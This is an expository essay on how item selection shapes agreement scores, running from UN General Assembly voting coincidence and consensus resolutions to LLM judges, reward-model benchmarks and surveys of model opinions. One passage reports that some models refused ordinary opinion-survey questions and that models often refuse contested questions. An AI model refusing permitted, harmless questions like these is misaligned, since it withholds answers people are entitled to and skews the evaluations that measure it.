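Häge and Hug treat a resolution adopted without a vote as if every member had voted yes. They acknowledge that governments with reservations sometimes join a consensus, but reply that such governments also sometimes cast recorded yes votes, which scholars still accept as evidence of preferences. They also point out that if the recorded votes were representative of the resolutions that nobody asked to vote on, perhaps 20 to 40 percent of states would have secretly opposed those resolutions too.

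Consensus resolutions aren't all trivial. Häge and Hug test this with the State Department's annual list of important UN decisions, which has included consensus resolutions since 1988. For long periods the department listed more consensus resolutions than votes, although a resolution put to a recorded vote was always more likely to be listed.

Recent sessions offer a rough test of the assumption, because the United States has begun to demand votes on texts that used to pass without one. In December 2025 the Danish delegate, speaking for the European Union, complained that "almost all previously consensual resolutions have been called to a vote" in the Third Committee, which deals with human rights and social questions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* records that a resolution on disaster risk reduction passed that day by 181 votes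 to 1, with only the United States opposed, and that one on the follow-up to the 1995 World Conference on Women passed by 179 to 3. Margins like these support Häge and Hug, since hardly any countries used the vote to reveal a hidden objection.

The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美, 北인권결의안 표결 요구하고 기권⋯ICC 조항에 반발* that the Third Committee had adopted its resolution on human rights in North Korea by consensus every year since 2016. In November 2026 the United States asked for a vote because it objected to a clause about the International Criminal Court that, according to the European Union, had been in the text for more than ten years. The resolution received 95 votes in favor and 14 against, and 58 states abstained, including the United States. By the State Department's scoring, the United States would get a full point with each of the other 57 abstainers and half a point with each of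 the 109 states that voted for or against, an average of 67 percent. If the committee had adopted the same text by consensus, it would have counted as 100 percent.

Some of the 33-point difference reflects a real change, because the United States had supported the resolution since 2004. But China, Russia and Iran voted no as soon as they had to vote, and they probably hadn't all just changed their minds about North Korea. Consensus can hide disagreement, so no simple rule for counting it will be right for every resolution.

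The near-unanimous votes also put consensus items into the voting record. Suppose two governments agree on half of 95 votes. If 40 resolutions that used to pass without a vote now come to a vote and both governments support them, their agreement rate rises from 50 to 65 percent. So leaving out resolutions adopted without a vote doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are contested.

### Does voting with the United States bring aid?

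Häge and Hug show that the treatment of consensus can affect research findings. They returned to Alesina and Dollar's study of foreign aid, which had found that countries voting with the United States received more American aid. The statistical model also allowed for income, trade, democracy, religion and other influences. Häge and Hug first repeated the analysis with the original agreement rates, then replaced them with S and kappa scores from a new dataset:

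| Measure of voting with the United States | Coefficient (standard error) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Alesina and Dollar's agreement rate | 0.042 (0.014) | Yes |
| S, votes only | −3.102 (1.996) | No |
| Kappa, votes only | 0.818 (1.052) | No |
| S, votes and consensus | 1.922 (1.016) | No |
| Kappa, votes and consensus | 3.659 (1.406) | Yes |

The measures use different scales, so the sizes of their coefficients aren't comparable, but a positive coefficient always means that countries closer to the United States received more aid. Only kappa with consensus included reproduces the original finding. If Alesina and Dollar had used S, the standard index, on votes alone, they would have found no significant effect.

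The table doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of consensus. S is a rescaled agreement rate, so switching to it shouldn't by itself reverse the sign of the original result. Häge and Hug attribute such discrepancies to differences in the underlying data. A comparison within their own dataset is fairer. There, adding consensus changes the coefficient for S from negative to positive and makes the coefficient for kappa significant. But the coefficient for S with consensus falls only just short of significance, so it differs less from kappa's than the last column suggests.

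Häge and Hug conclude that there is "very little evidence, if any" that UN voting affects aid. When they apply kappa with consensus to Japan, voting with Japan has no significant effect on the total aid a country receives, contrary to what Alesina and Dollar found. The American result also disappears when they use only the decisions that the State Department considered important.

### What consensus items can show about a model

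Agreement on resolutions adopted by consensus is 100 percent by definition, because any government that opposes a resolution can force a vote on it. An AI model can't exclude items this way. If an evaluator identifies consensus items from people's answers alone, the model can still answer differently, so its agreement on those items is a real finding.

Failures on consensus items can matter more than anything else in the test. If nearly everyone rejects a reply that helps a user poison a neighbor, a model that prefers that reply has departed from a value shared by people with very different politics and tastes. This is the best reason to keep consensus items in an evaluation, and it parallels Häge and Hug's argument that consensus is evidence of common ground.

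The total score detects these failures poorly, though. In a pool of 900 consensus items and 100 contested ones, one model might pass all 900 and match a person on 60 of the contested items. Another might fail 20 consensus items, including the one about poison, and match the person on 80 contested items. Both agree with the person on 960 items, or 96 percent. The second model's extra matches on disputed questions of style offset 20 failures that should worry its developer.

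Passing the consensus items shows much less about a judge's preferences. For example, when one reply is more accurate and shorter, a judge who puts accuracy first and a judge who puts brevity first will pick the same reply. Passing such items therefore rules out only judges with very unusual preferences or little competence.

Including many items that everyone answers alike can also make a model look nearly human. In *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time. If OpenAI had added an equal number of pairs with an obvious winner, and the grader and experts had judged them all correctly, the figures would have been 82.9 and 85.4 percent. With nine obvious pairs for every original one, they would have been 96.6 and 97.1 percent. The gap would have fallen from 5.1 points to half a point without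 any improvement in the grader.

A mixture like this could also explain part of the gap between reward models' best scores on JudgeBench (64.3 percent) and on the original RewardBench (over 95 percent). A model that got 64.3 percent of difficult pairs and every easy pair right would score 95 percent on a pool with 86 percent easy pairs. This calculation doesn't show that RewardBench has that many easy pairs, and the two tests also differ in subject matter.

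Items that experts all answer alike can still be hard for models. On a test of correctness such as JudgeBench, experts may all agree which of two proofs is valid while a reward model gets it wrong. Consensus items of this kind separate models by competence. A model that improves on them has become better at checking proofs, but may be no closer to people's views on questions where informed people differ.

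Evaluators can raise the consensus share by leaving out ties. People often call a tie when neither reply is clearly better, so this tends to remove the closest comparisons. In *DualEval*, for example, a proprietary reward model scored 87.5 percent on mathematics pairs with ties excluded. Suppose ties had made up a quarter of all the pairs and the reward model had picked a winner in each. With half credit for those pairs, as in *GDPval*, its score would be 0.75 × 87.5 + 0.25 × 50 = 78.1 percent. The model's judgments would be the same, but the lower score would include the pairs in which people saw little difference between the replies.

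## How can the choice of items decide which model looks more human?

If two models both agree with a person on every consensus item, adding more of these items narrows the gap between the models but never changes which one scores higher. The order can change when one model is better on consensus items and the other is better on contested ones. Suppose model A agrees with the person on 98 percent of consensus items and 50 percent of contested items, while model B agrees on 90 percent and 70 percent.

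| Consensus share of the pool | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64.4% | 76.0% | B by 11.6 points |
| 50% | 74.0% | 80.0% | B by 6.0 points |
| 70% | 83.6% | 84.0% | B by 0.4 points |
| 90% | 93.2% | 88.0% | A by 5.2 points |

Model A is 8 points ahead on consensus items, and Model B is 20 points ahead on contested items. If c is the share of consensus items in the pool, the models tie when 8c = 20(1 − c), or when c is about 71 percent. Below that share Model B looks more human, and above it Model A does.

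Collecting more items wouldn't show which model is more human-like, because a larger pool with the same mixture would give the same scores with less random error. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help either. For pairs of replies in random order, kappa only rescales the agreement rate, so the leader still changes with the mixture. Model B leads by 0.52 to 0.29 when 30 percent of the items are consensus items, and Model A leads by 0.86 to 0.76 when 90 percent are.

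### France, Papua New Guinea and the United States

This reversal occurs in UN votes. The US State Department breaks down its 2024 voting coincidence figures by subject, and readers can use its counts to calculate the figure for votes that didn't concern Israel.

| Coincidence with the United States, 2024 | France | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 votes | 72% | 60% |
| 15 Israel-related votes | 13% | 90% |
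| The other 80 votes | 83% | 54% |
| 19 "important" votes | 61% | 87% |

Fifteen resolutions, or 16 percent of the recorded votes, were related to Israel. The United States voted against 13 of the 15, while most members voted for them, so these resolutions lower most countries' coincidence with the United States. Papua New Guinea voted against all 15, which raises its figure. If 27 percent of the votes had concerned Israel and both countries had kept their coincidence rates on each kind of vote, they would have tied.

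That share is plausible. In *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated*, Coggins and Morse (2024) write that nearly 25 percent of all UN roll-call votes since the end of the Cold War have been about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They argue that the voting data give too much weight to disputes in which the United States is in the minority and too little to areas of consensus, and so exaggerate American isolation.

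The 2024 figures support this argument's point about consensus more than its point about Israel. Average coincidence was 46 percent on all votes and 22 percent on the Israel-related ones, which implies about 50 percent on the rest. Leaving out the Israel-related votes therefore adds only 4 or 5 points, while counting consensus resolutions adds 39.

The State Department tries to choose a better pool with its list of "important" votes. By law, the list covers issues that directly affected important US interests and on which the United States lobbied extensively. Coggins and Morse note that only one of the 30 resolutions on the previous year's list concerned Israel, even though the subject took up so many of the roll calls. But the list changes, and in 2024, 7 of the 19 important votes (37 percent) concerned Israel. That was more than twice Israel's share of the full record, so Papua New Guinea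 finished far ahead of France.

Changing the pool of votes barely changed the average for all members, which was 49 percent on the important votes and 46 percent on all votes. Individual countries' rates changed much more. Argentina rose from 82 to 97 percent, while Germany fell from 72 to 63 percent and Russia from 28 to 3 percent.

A reader who doesn't know which items a figure covers can mistake a change of items for a change of policy. In a table of Western countries' voting agreement with the United States, the Jewish Virtual Library gives an average of 46 percent for 2008, 76 percent for 2010 and 52 percent for 2017. Half of the 28 countries have a 2010 score of exactly 77.8 percent, or seven ninths. That would be unlikely over a full year of votes, so the 2010 column probably comes from a short list of important votes.

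Governments can also change the pool of resolutions that go to a vote. According to News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026), the United States opposed 90 percent of the resolutions the Assembly adopted by vote in 2025, compared with 54 percent in 2024. Some of the rise reflects new American positions, and some probably reflects American demands for votes on texts that used to pass by consensus.

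### What happened when scholars used a fuller record

Most scholars take their UN votes from an existing dataset, so whoever compiled it has already chosen which votes they can draw on. Fjelstul and colleagues found large gaps in the standard dataset. Votes on amendments made up 17 percent of its entries before 1975, but only 1.5 percent in the later years that had any amendment votes. It had no failed resolutions, amendments or paragraph votes between 1975 and 1996.

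The replacement dataset that Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby describe in *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* covers more than 22,000 decisions from 1946 to 2023, including failed proposals and resolutions that passed without a vote. They repeated several published analyses with the new data and reported the results in the *Online Supplementary Material to Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*.

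| Effect that the study estimated | Coefficient with older data (standard error) | Coefficient with new data (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar UN voting on conflict between two states | −0.947 (0.212) | −0.319 (0.188) |
| Trump's first presidency on the distance between the US and other Western states | 0.141 (0.027) | 0.050 (0.028) |
| Voting concessions to Japan on Asian Development Bank payments | 1.006 (1.55) | 3.822 (1.41) |
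| Voting concessions to the US on Asian Development Bank payments | 2.059 (0.62) | 1.379 (0.81) |

The conflict result comes from Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace*, but from a different model than the one Häge repeated. In this logistic model, a one-point rise in the S score cut the estimated odds of conflict by 61 percent with the older data and 27 percent with the new data. With the new data, the effect was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

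With the older data, countries that made voting concessions to the United States received significantly more money from the Asian Development Bank, and those that made concessions to Japan did not. With the new data, only the effect of concessions to Japan is significant at the 5 percent level. Another study had found that agreement among European Union members rose around the time of the Lisbon Treaty, which changed how the Union makes foreign policy. In the new data, agreement barely rose.

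Kilby had found that the World Bank approves projects faster for countries that vote with the United States on important questions, and this effect grew stronger while some other findings weakened.

The thousands of extra decisions can't explain the change in the conflict study. When Fjelstul and colleagues used only votes that appear in both datasets, the coefficient was −0.250, even closer to zero. The drop must therefore come from votes that the new dataset excludes or records differently, or from the way the scores were calculated. Classification is one possible source, because a researcher who selects "draft resolutions" from the older dataset gets 231 votes that weren't final votes on a resolution and misses 292 that were.

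### How do AI test sets get their items?

People who build AI tests often remove items they consider unreliable. One common rule is to discard close calls, as *DualEval* did with ties. Another is to keep a pair only if several annotators chose the same reply. Both rules remove some careless answers, but they also remove real disagreement.

Suppose half of the collected pairs are clear, with 95 percent of people preferring the same reply, and half are close, with 60 percent preferring one reply and 40 percent the other. The test builder asks three annotators about each pair and keeps the pairs on which they are unanimous:

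- Clear pairs survive 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 86 percent of the time.
- Close pairs survive 0.60³ + 0.40³ = 28 percent of the time.

The test builder's filter, meant to produce cleaner labels, raises the share of clear pairs in the pool from 50 to 75 percent. If Models A and B have the same agreement rates on clear pairs as they had on consensus items, and the same rates on close pairs as on contested items, Model B leads by 80 to 74 percent before the filter and Model A leads by about 86 to 85 percent after it.

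Keeping only pairs on which three annotators agree doesn't guarantee a consensus. On the close pairs that pass this filter, a fourth annotator would agree with the other three only 55 percent of the time, because most of their agreement was due to chance.

Test builders also choose prompts that existing models fail, because a test that every model passes can't separate one model from another. But the scores then depend on which model's failures they used. For example, two models might each agree with people on 800 of 1,000 items, with 100 of their 200 failures in common. If a test builder keeps all 200 items that the first model fails, plus a random 200 of the others, the first model scores 50 percent and the second about 69 percent, although they did equally well on the full set. Using the second model's failures instead would reverse the scores.

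One way to avoid this is to select items with one group of models and score a different group. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) did this on five benchmarks. They used models from half of the developers to find items that didn't particularly favor any model family, then scored the other developers' models on those items. They kept the original balance of subjects and difficulty, and drew random subsets of the same length to see how many changes came from shortening the test alone.

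The overall rankings stayed very similar, with a tau-b between 0.900 and 0.948. But in four of the five benchmarks, among pairs of models from different families that had started within one point of each other, between 31 and 47 percent swapped places. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than in the typical random subset. The fifth benchmark showed no such excess.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the mix of subjects by building 1,000-item tests in four ways: at random, by balancing subjects, and by copying the subject mix of either of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. It repeated this 100 times. A model's accuracy varied across the four methods by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 points in Korean, and some pairs of models changed order.

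Neither experiment measured agreement with human preferences, so neither shows how often choosing different items would reverse a ranking of models by that agreement. But on questions of preference, people's answers vary as well as the models', so the choice of items could have a larger effect.

### Which survey questions should a model answer?

Researchers who compare a model's opinions with people's usually borrow questions from existing surveys. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, both from 2023, established the practice using questions from American and international polls. Pollsters wrote those questions to learn about human populations, and nobody chose them to represent the value judgments an AI model makes in use.

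Researchers then narrow the list further. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) started from the World Values Survey and removed questions that call for personal experience or have objective answers, which left 144. To compare a model with people at different times, it could use only the 75 that appeared in three successive rounds. Any conclusion about change over time therefore rests on questions that the survey's organizers chose to repeat.

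The choice of topics matters because a model can resemble different groups on different subjects. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites an earlier finding that two OpenAI models with typically liberal opinions gave notably conservative answers about religion. A survey with more questions on religion would have placed the same models further to the right.

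Khan and colleagues tested whether a few topics can represent the rest. They divided 65 countries among five leading models of the time and asked each model to answer a 24-question survey as a person from each of its countries would. The survey produces scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance. The researchers grouped the countries by all six scores, regrouped them using every smaller combination of dimensions, and measured how well each new grouping matched the original on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

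The match was close to chance with only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more. Some of that rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five of the six dimensions shares most of its data with the full one. The poor match with few dimensions is more informative. It also appeared in the human survey data, so it is hard to generalize from a few topics about people as well as models.

The answer options can matter as much as the question. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues later repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favored some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

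The two results are consistent, since a person with no strong view may still lean one way when forced to choose. But they would produce very different agreement rates. If most people also chose the neutral answer when it was offered, GPT-4o would match nearly all of them on that version of the survey. On the forced-choice version, its score would depend on which way people lean.

Refusals also change which models are compared. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used ten survey questions to place 12 models on a map of the world's cultures. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and a model built for Arabic speakers refused a question about national pride. The researchers left both off the map.

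Another solution is to use only questions that every model answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, identifies such a subset. This puts all models on the same items, but the model that refuses the most questions determines which items remain. Models often refuse the questions on which people disagree most, so the remaining items will tend to overstate agreement.

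A short list of questions also gives little protection against noise. Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much each model's answer to each question varied when they repeated it or reworded the instructions, then compared this with the differences between models. In 49 of 117 cases, the variation within one model was larger. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. The researchers' formula deliberately overstates the noise by adding its two sources together. Most of the models were also small or old, and newer ones may be steadier. But GPT-4o, a large model, still varied more than the models differed from each other on 6 of the 10 questions.

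The choice of survey can affect the agreement score more than a new generation of models might. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) used a language model to predict individuals' answers. Average agreement, rescaled to allow for different answer formats, was 75.7 percent on the Twin-2K-500 dataset but 61.1 percent on 133 questions from a large American political survey. On contested subjects, such as the war in Gaza and the 2024 presidential election, the model predicted nearly the same answer for everyone. On 40 of the 133 questions, its predictions gave no useful information about how respondents differed.

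### What makes an item pool defensible?

An evaluator can defend an item pool by naming the population of situations it represents and the rule for drawing items from that population, as in "a random sample of the requests that users sent to this assistant in March." A description like "1,000 challenging and diverse prompts" leaves out both, so nobody can tell which prompts were eligible but not chosen.

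Fjelstul and colleagues give such a definition for the United Nations. They include every decision on a resolution in the full Assembly, whether it passed or failed, with or without a vote. They exclude committee decisions because the Assembly normally repeats them. This rule misses about 60 drafts that failed in committee, but because it is explicit, the researchers could identify the gap and plan to fill it.

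The rule should also specify how to count near-duplicates. A UN resolution can have up to a dozen separate votes on its paragraphs before the final one. The US State Department used to count them all, so one resolution could have 13 times the weight of another. It now counts only the final vote, because the repetition distorted its figures. The European Social Survey asked some questions in three wordings, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* counts each set of three as one question. AI test sets that contain many versions of the same prompt need a similar rule.

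An evaluator can sample randomly and still include enough contested items by drawing from consensus and contested items separately. Suppose 90 percent of the requests to an assistant are consensus items. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 100 contested items, and a score of 50 percent on those would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If the evaluator instead draws 500 of each kind at random, the margin falls to about 4 points.

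The evaluator must then weight the two groups by their real shares. Without weights, Model B beats Model A by 80 to 74 percent. With weights of 90 and 10 percent, Model A wins by 93.2 to 88.0. Oversampling contested items is harmless if the evaluator knows how common they are, but otherwise it can lead the evaluator to pick the wrong model for that assistant.

Weighting items by how often they occur isn't always right. Requests for help with poisoning someone are rare, so a pool that mirrors ordinary use would give them almost no influence. A developer choosing a model to moderate political arguments might care only about contested items. Whether Model A or Model B is the right choice can depend on which population of items the model has to handle.

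Because the choice of items is partly a judgment, evaluators should make it before seeing the scores. Khan and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators adopt preregistration, the social science practice of publishing a study's plan before running it. For an agreement test, the plan would have to specify the population, the sampling rule, and how to treat ties and refusals. An evaluator who can't determine the consensus share can still calculate the share at which the ranking would change, which here is 71 percent. If every plausible share is well above that, Model A is ahead, but if the plausible range runs from 60 to 80 percent, the evaluator can't tell which model is ahead.

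## What should a model be compared with when people disagree?

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first of two replies and 30 percent prefer the second. Two random people both pick the first reply 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both pick the second 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58 percent of the time. A model that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time, which is 12 percentage points higher than the rate at which two random people agree with each other.

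In general, if a share m of people give the commoner answer, two random people agree m² + (1 − m)² of the time. A model that gives the commoner answer agrees with a random person m of the time, so it is ahead unless people are unanimous or evenly split:

| People giving the commoner answer | Two random people agree | Majority-picking model agrees with a random person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
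| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model can have this lead without having any one person's preferences. On ten unrelated questions that each divide people 70 to 30, only 2.8 percent of people would take the majority side every time, and on 100 such questions practically nobody would. A model that perfectly imitated one random person, unusual views included, would look worse because it would agree with other people on such questions only 58 percent of the time.

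So a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. *GDPval* reports 70.8 percent agreement between experts and 65.7 percent between the automated grader and experts. Leaving ties aside, if the experts had split in the same proportion on every comparison, that split would have been about 82 to 18, and a grader that always sided with the majority would have scored 82 percent. If they were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no grader could have scored above 70.8 percent. The automated grader may therefore have been anywhere from 5 to 17 points short of the best possible score.

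### What does a pooled label change?

Many evaluators compare a model with a pooled label, which is a steadier target than one person's answer. In the 70/30 example, one person gives the minority answer 30 percent of the time, but the majority of a panel of five gives it only 16 percent of the time. Any other person will therefore agree with the panel more often than with one of its members:

| Target | Target is the commoner answer | Another random person agrees with it |
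|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of 3 | 78% | 61% |
| Majority of 5 | 84% | 63% |
| Majority of 9 | 90% | 66% |
| Majority of everyone | 100% | 70% |

A model that answers exactly as a random person would agrees with a five-person majority 63 percent of the time. Two people agree with each other only 58 percent of the time, so an evaluator who compares the two rates will wrongly conclude that the model is better than a person. A fair comparison gives a person the same task as the model. The evaluator holds out one member of the panel, pools the others' answers, and checks how often the held-out person matches the result. Repeating this for every member gives the human baseline.

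A model can beat this baseline too. If the target is the majority choice among everyone, a model that always picks that choice scores 100 percent, while a held-out person scores 70 percent. The model predicts the majority very well, which may be all a developer needs from an LLM judge, but it still doesn't have a person's preferences.

### Three benchmarks with a matched human baseline

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatched comparison in software engineering research. Zeng and colleagues correlated GPT-4's ratings of commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change to a program, with the average ratings of six people. The result was close to the correlations between pairs of people, and they took this as evidence that GPT-4 performed comparably. But the average GPT-4 was compared with is a steadier target than the individual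 ratings used to compare people with each other.

He and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings from that study and two others, using the LLM judge that each study had found to be the best:

| Task | Items | Human ratings per item | What people rated | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | Content adequacy, conciseness, fluency | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | How well they convey what changed and why | GPT-4 |
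| Samples of code | 124 | 9 | Readability | Mistral Large |

All the ratings used five-point scales, and the pooled label was the median. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which extends Scott's pi to more than two raters. Like pi, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The version they used gives more weight to larger differences between ratings.

The researchers then sorted the items by how much people agreed. For commit messages, high consensus meant six identical ratings, partial consensus meant a spread of one point, and low consensus meant a spread of two points or more. The low-consensus group contained 45 percent of the messages for "what" and 50 percent for "why". Human alpha in this group was 0.24 for "what" and 0.40 for "why", compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for all messages.

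In the results below, "people with each other" is the baseline that evaluators often use, and "held-out person" is the matched one.

| Items | Judge with pooled label | People with each other | Held-out person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All items** | | | |
| Summaries, content adequacy (Java) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Summaries, content adequacy (Python) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, what | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
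| Commit messages, why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| **Low-consensus items** | | | |
| Summaries, content adequacy (Java) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Summaries, content adequacy (Python) | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Commit messages, what | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

He and colleagues define the raw gap as the difference between human agreement and the judge's score, and the matched gap as the difference between the held-out person's score and the judge's. On all items, the raw gap favored the judge for readability and for the "why" of commit messages. The matched gap favored people in all nine comparisons the researchers made, including these, counting Java and Python separately. However, the readability gap of 0.12 was not statistically significant, and the "why" gap was only 0.03.

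They also compared the judge with individual raters. The 70/30 arithmetic gives a model an advantage in this comparison if it stays close to the majority view, yet people still did better in all nine cases, and only the readability difference was small enough to be due to chance. Failing to share people's quirks therefore doesn't fully explain why these judges did worse.

Much of the shortfall came from items on which people agreed. When all three people gave a summary the same rating for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with that rating was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python.

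Newer models didn't close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. On the "why" of commit messages, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, while GPT-4 scored 0.75. The prompts may have lowered their scores, because the original studies had chosen them for older models.

### Why do models seem to beat people on contested items?

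*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already grouped items by human uncertainty. According to He and colleagues, it showed that an automatic evaluator can agree with the majority label on disputed items more closely than people agree with one another. It recommended reporting results separately for each level of consensus. He and colleagues added the comparison with a held-out person and tested whether the apparent advantage was real.

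Most of GPT-4's raw lead on the "why" of low-consensus commit messages came from the baseline. GPT-4 led by 0.24 on the raw gap but by only 0.06 on the matched gap, and the smaller lead was not significant.

The rest can come from how the items are selected. Suppose an evaluator asks two people about many pairs of replies and keeps only the pairs on which they disagreed. The two people's agreement on those pairs is zero. Any third judge, even a coin flip, must match exactly one of them on each pair, so its average agreement with them is 50 percent, which is 50 points above the human baseline.

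Matching the baseline doesn't solve this, because the same ratings still determine both which items count as contested and how well people agree on them. He and colleagues used two controls:

- **Splitting the panel.** Three of the six people who rated each commit message decided which messages were contested, and the other three supplied the human baseline and the pooled label. The researchers averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. GPT-4's lead on "why" fell to 0.03.
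- **Putting a person in the judge's place.** The researchers removed one rater, used the remaining raters to identify the contested items, and scored the removed person as if that person were the LLM judge. They repeated this for each rater.

Using a person as the judge showed more clearly for code summaries that the method can make an ordinary rater look superhuman. GPT-4-turbo had led a matched baseline by 0.43 in both languages on content adequacy where consensus was low. A person in its place led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, with the same two raters as the reference, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

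Selection also inflates people's agreement on unanimous commit messages, where their alpha is 1 because the researchers chose messages with identical ratings. When one person was held out and only the other five raters determined which messages were unanimous, the held-out person's alpha was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both, so selection doesn't account for all of its shortfall on these messages.

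These results don't show that the models are worse than people on contested items. For the "why" of disputed commit messages, GPT-4 agreed with the panel about as well as a person did. When the researchers compared it with individual raters, it had a small but significant lead of 0.07, as one would expect of a judge that stays near the middle of human opinion.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for each group make it hard to rank many judges, so He and colleagues also propose a single score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. It uses three average distances for each item:

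- H, between two people's ratings
- J, between the judge's rating and a person's
- R, between a random rating and a person's, where the random ratings follow the overall frequencies in the human data

Each item's weight w is R − H, or zero if people are further apart than random ratings would be. The score is then:

HCA = sum of w(R − J) / sum of w(R − H)

A judge that rates at random scores about 0, and one as close to people as they are to each other scores 1. He and colleagues give an example with three items and all five ratings equally common:

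| Human ratings | H | R | Weight | Judge's rating | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not used |

The top of the fraction is 2.00 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.00 = 2.67 and the bottom is 2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44, so HCA is 0.60.

On the item with ratings of 4, 4 and 3, the judge is closer to the people than they are to each other, because it gave the most common rating. On that item alone, this majority-picking advantage would give the judge a score of 1.5. So 1 is not a true ceiling for HCA, despite its name. On code readability, CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents negotiate a rating, scored 1.13. He et al. warn that such a score need not mean more accurate judgment.

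On the other two benchmarks, every judge scored below 1. GPT-4 scored 0.75 on the "what" of commit messages and 0.87 on the "why", while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 and 0.76.

The weights make HCA less useful for questions of value. Low-consensus messages make up half of the "why" data but receive 17 percent of the weight. For content adequacy in Java, unanimous summaries make up 51 percent of the items but receive 88 percent of the weight. That is reasonable if disagreement is mostly noise. But if people disagree because they want different things, HCA gives the least weight to the items that would show which people the model agrees with. He et al. recommend reporting HCA alongside the results for each group, and keeping human reviewers for contested items.

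### Can a model take one person's place?

An evaluator may only want to know whether a model can replace a human rater. Calderon and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They leave out each rater in turn and check whether the model matches the remaining raters about as well as that rater does. They tried the test with six models on ten datasets and found that models can sometimes replace human raters.

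The test needs the same people to rate every item, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human ratings of each, then replaces one of those ratings with the model's. The model passes if raters in the mixed panels agree with each other about as well as those in the all-human panels, within a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

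A model that passes preserves what the raters have in common. A model that always picks the majority answer would pass easily. In the 70/30 example, any two people agree 58 percent of the time. If the model replaces one person on a panel of three, two of the three pairs include the model and agree 70 percent of the time, so average agreement rises to 66 percent. But the model's place on the panel can no longer go to someone with the minority view.

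### TASTE: 60 percent against 77

Human baselines matter most when experts find a judgment difficult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

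Before the discussions, researchers choosing between two proposals for the same question agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, so a model that guessed would have looked almost as good as an expert. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments in this group that rated the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs.

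The label for each pair is one researcher's preference, which is a less steady target than a pooled label. To estimate how often people would match it, Baig and colleagues drew scores from two other researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first. The two proposals in a pair could get their scores from different people, which adds noise. Human agreement was 77 percent by this method, and 83 percent on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. The other researchers' scores played no part in choosing the pairs, so the design avoids the selection problem that He and colleagues identified.

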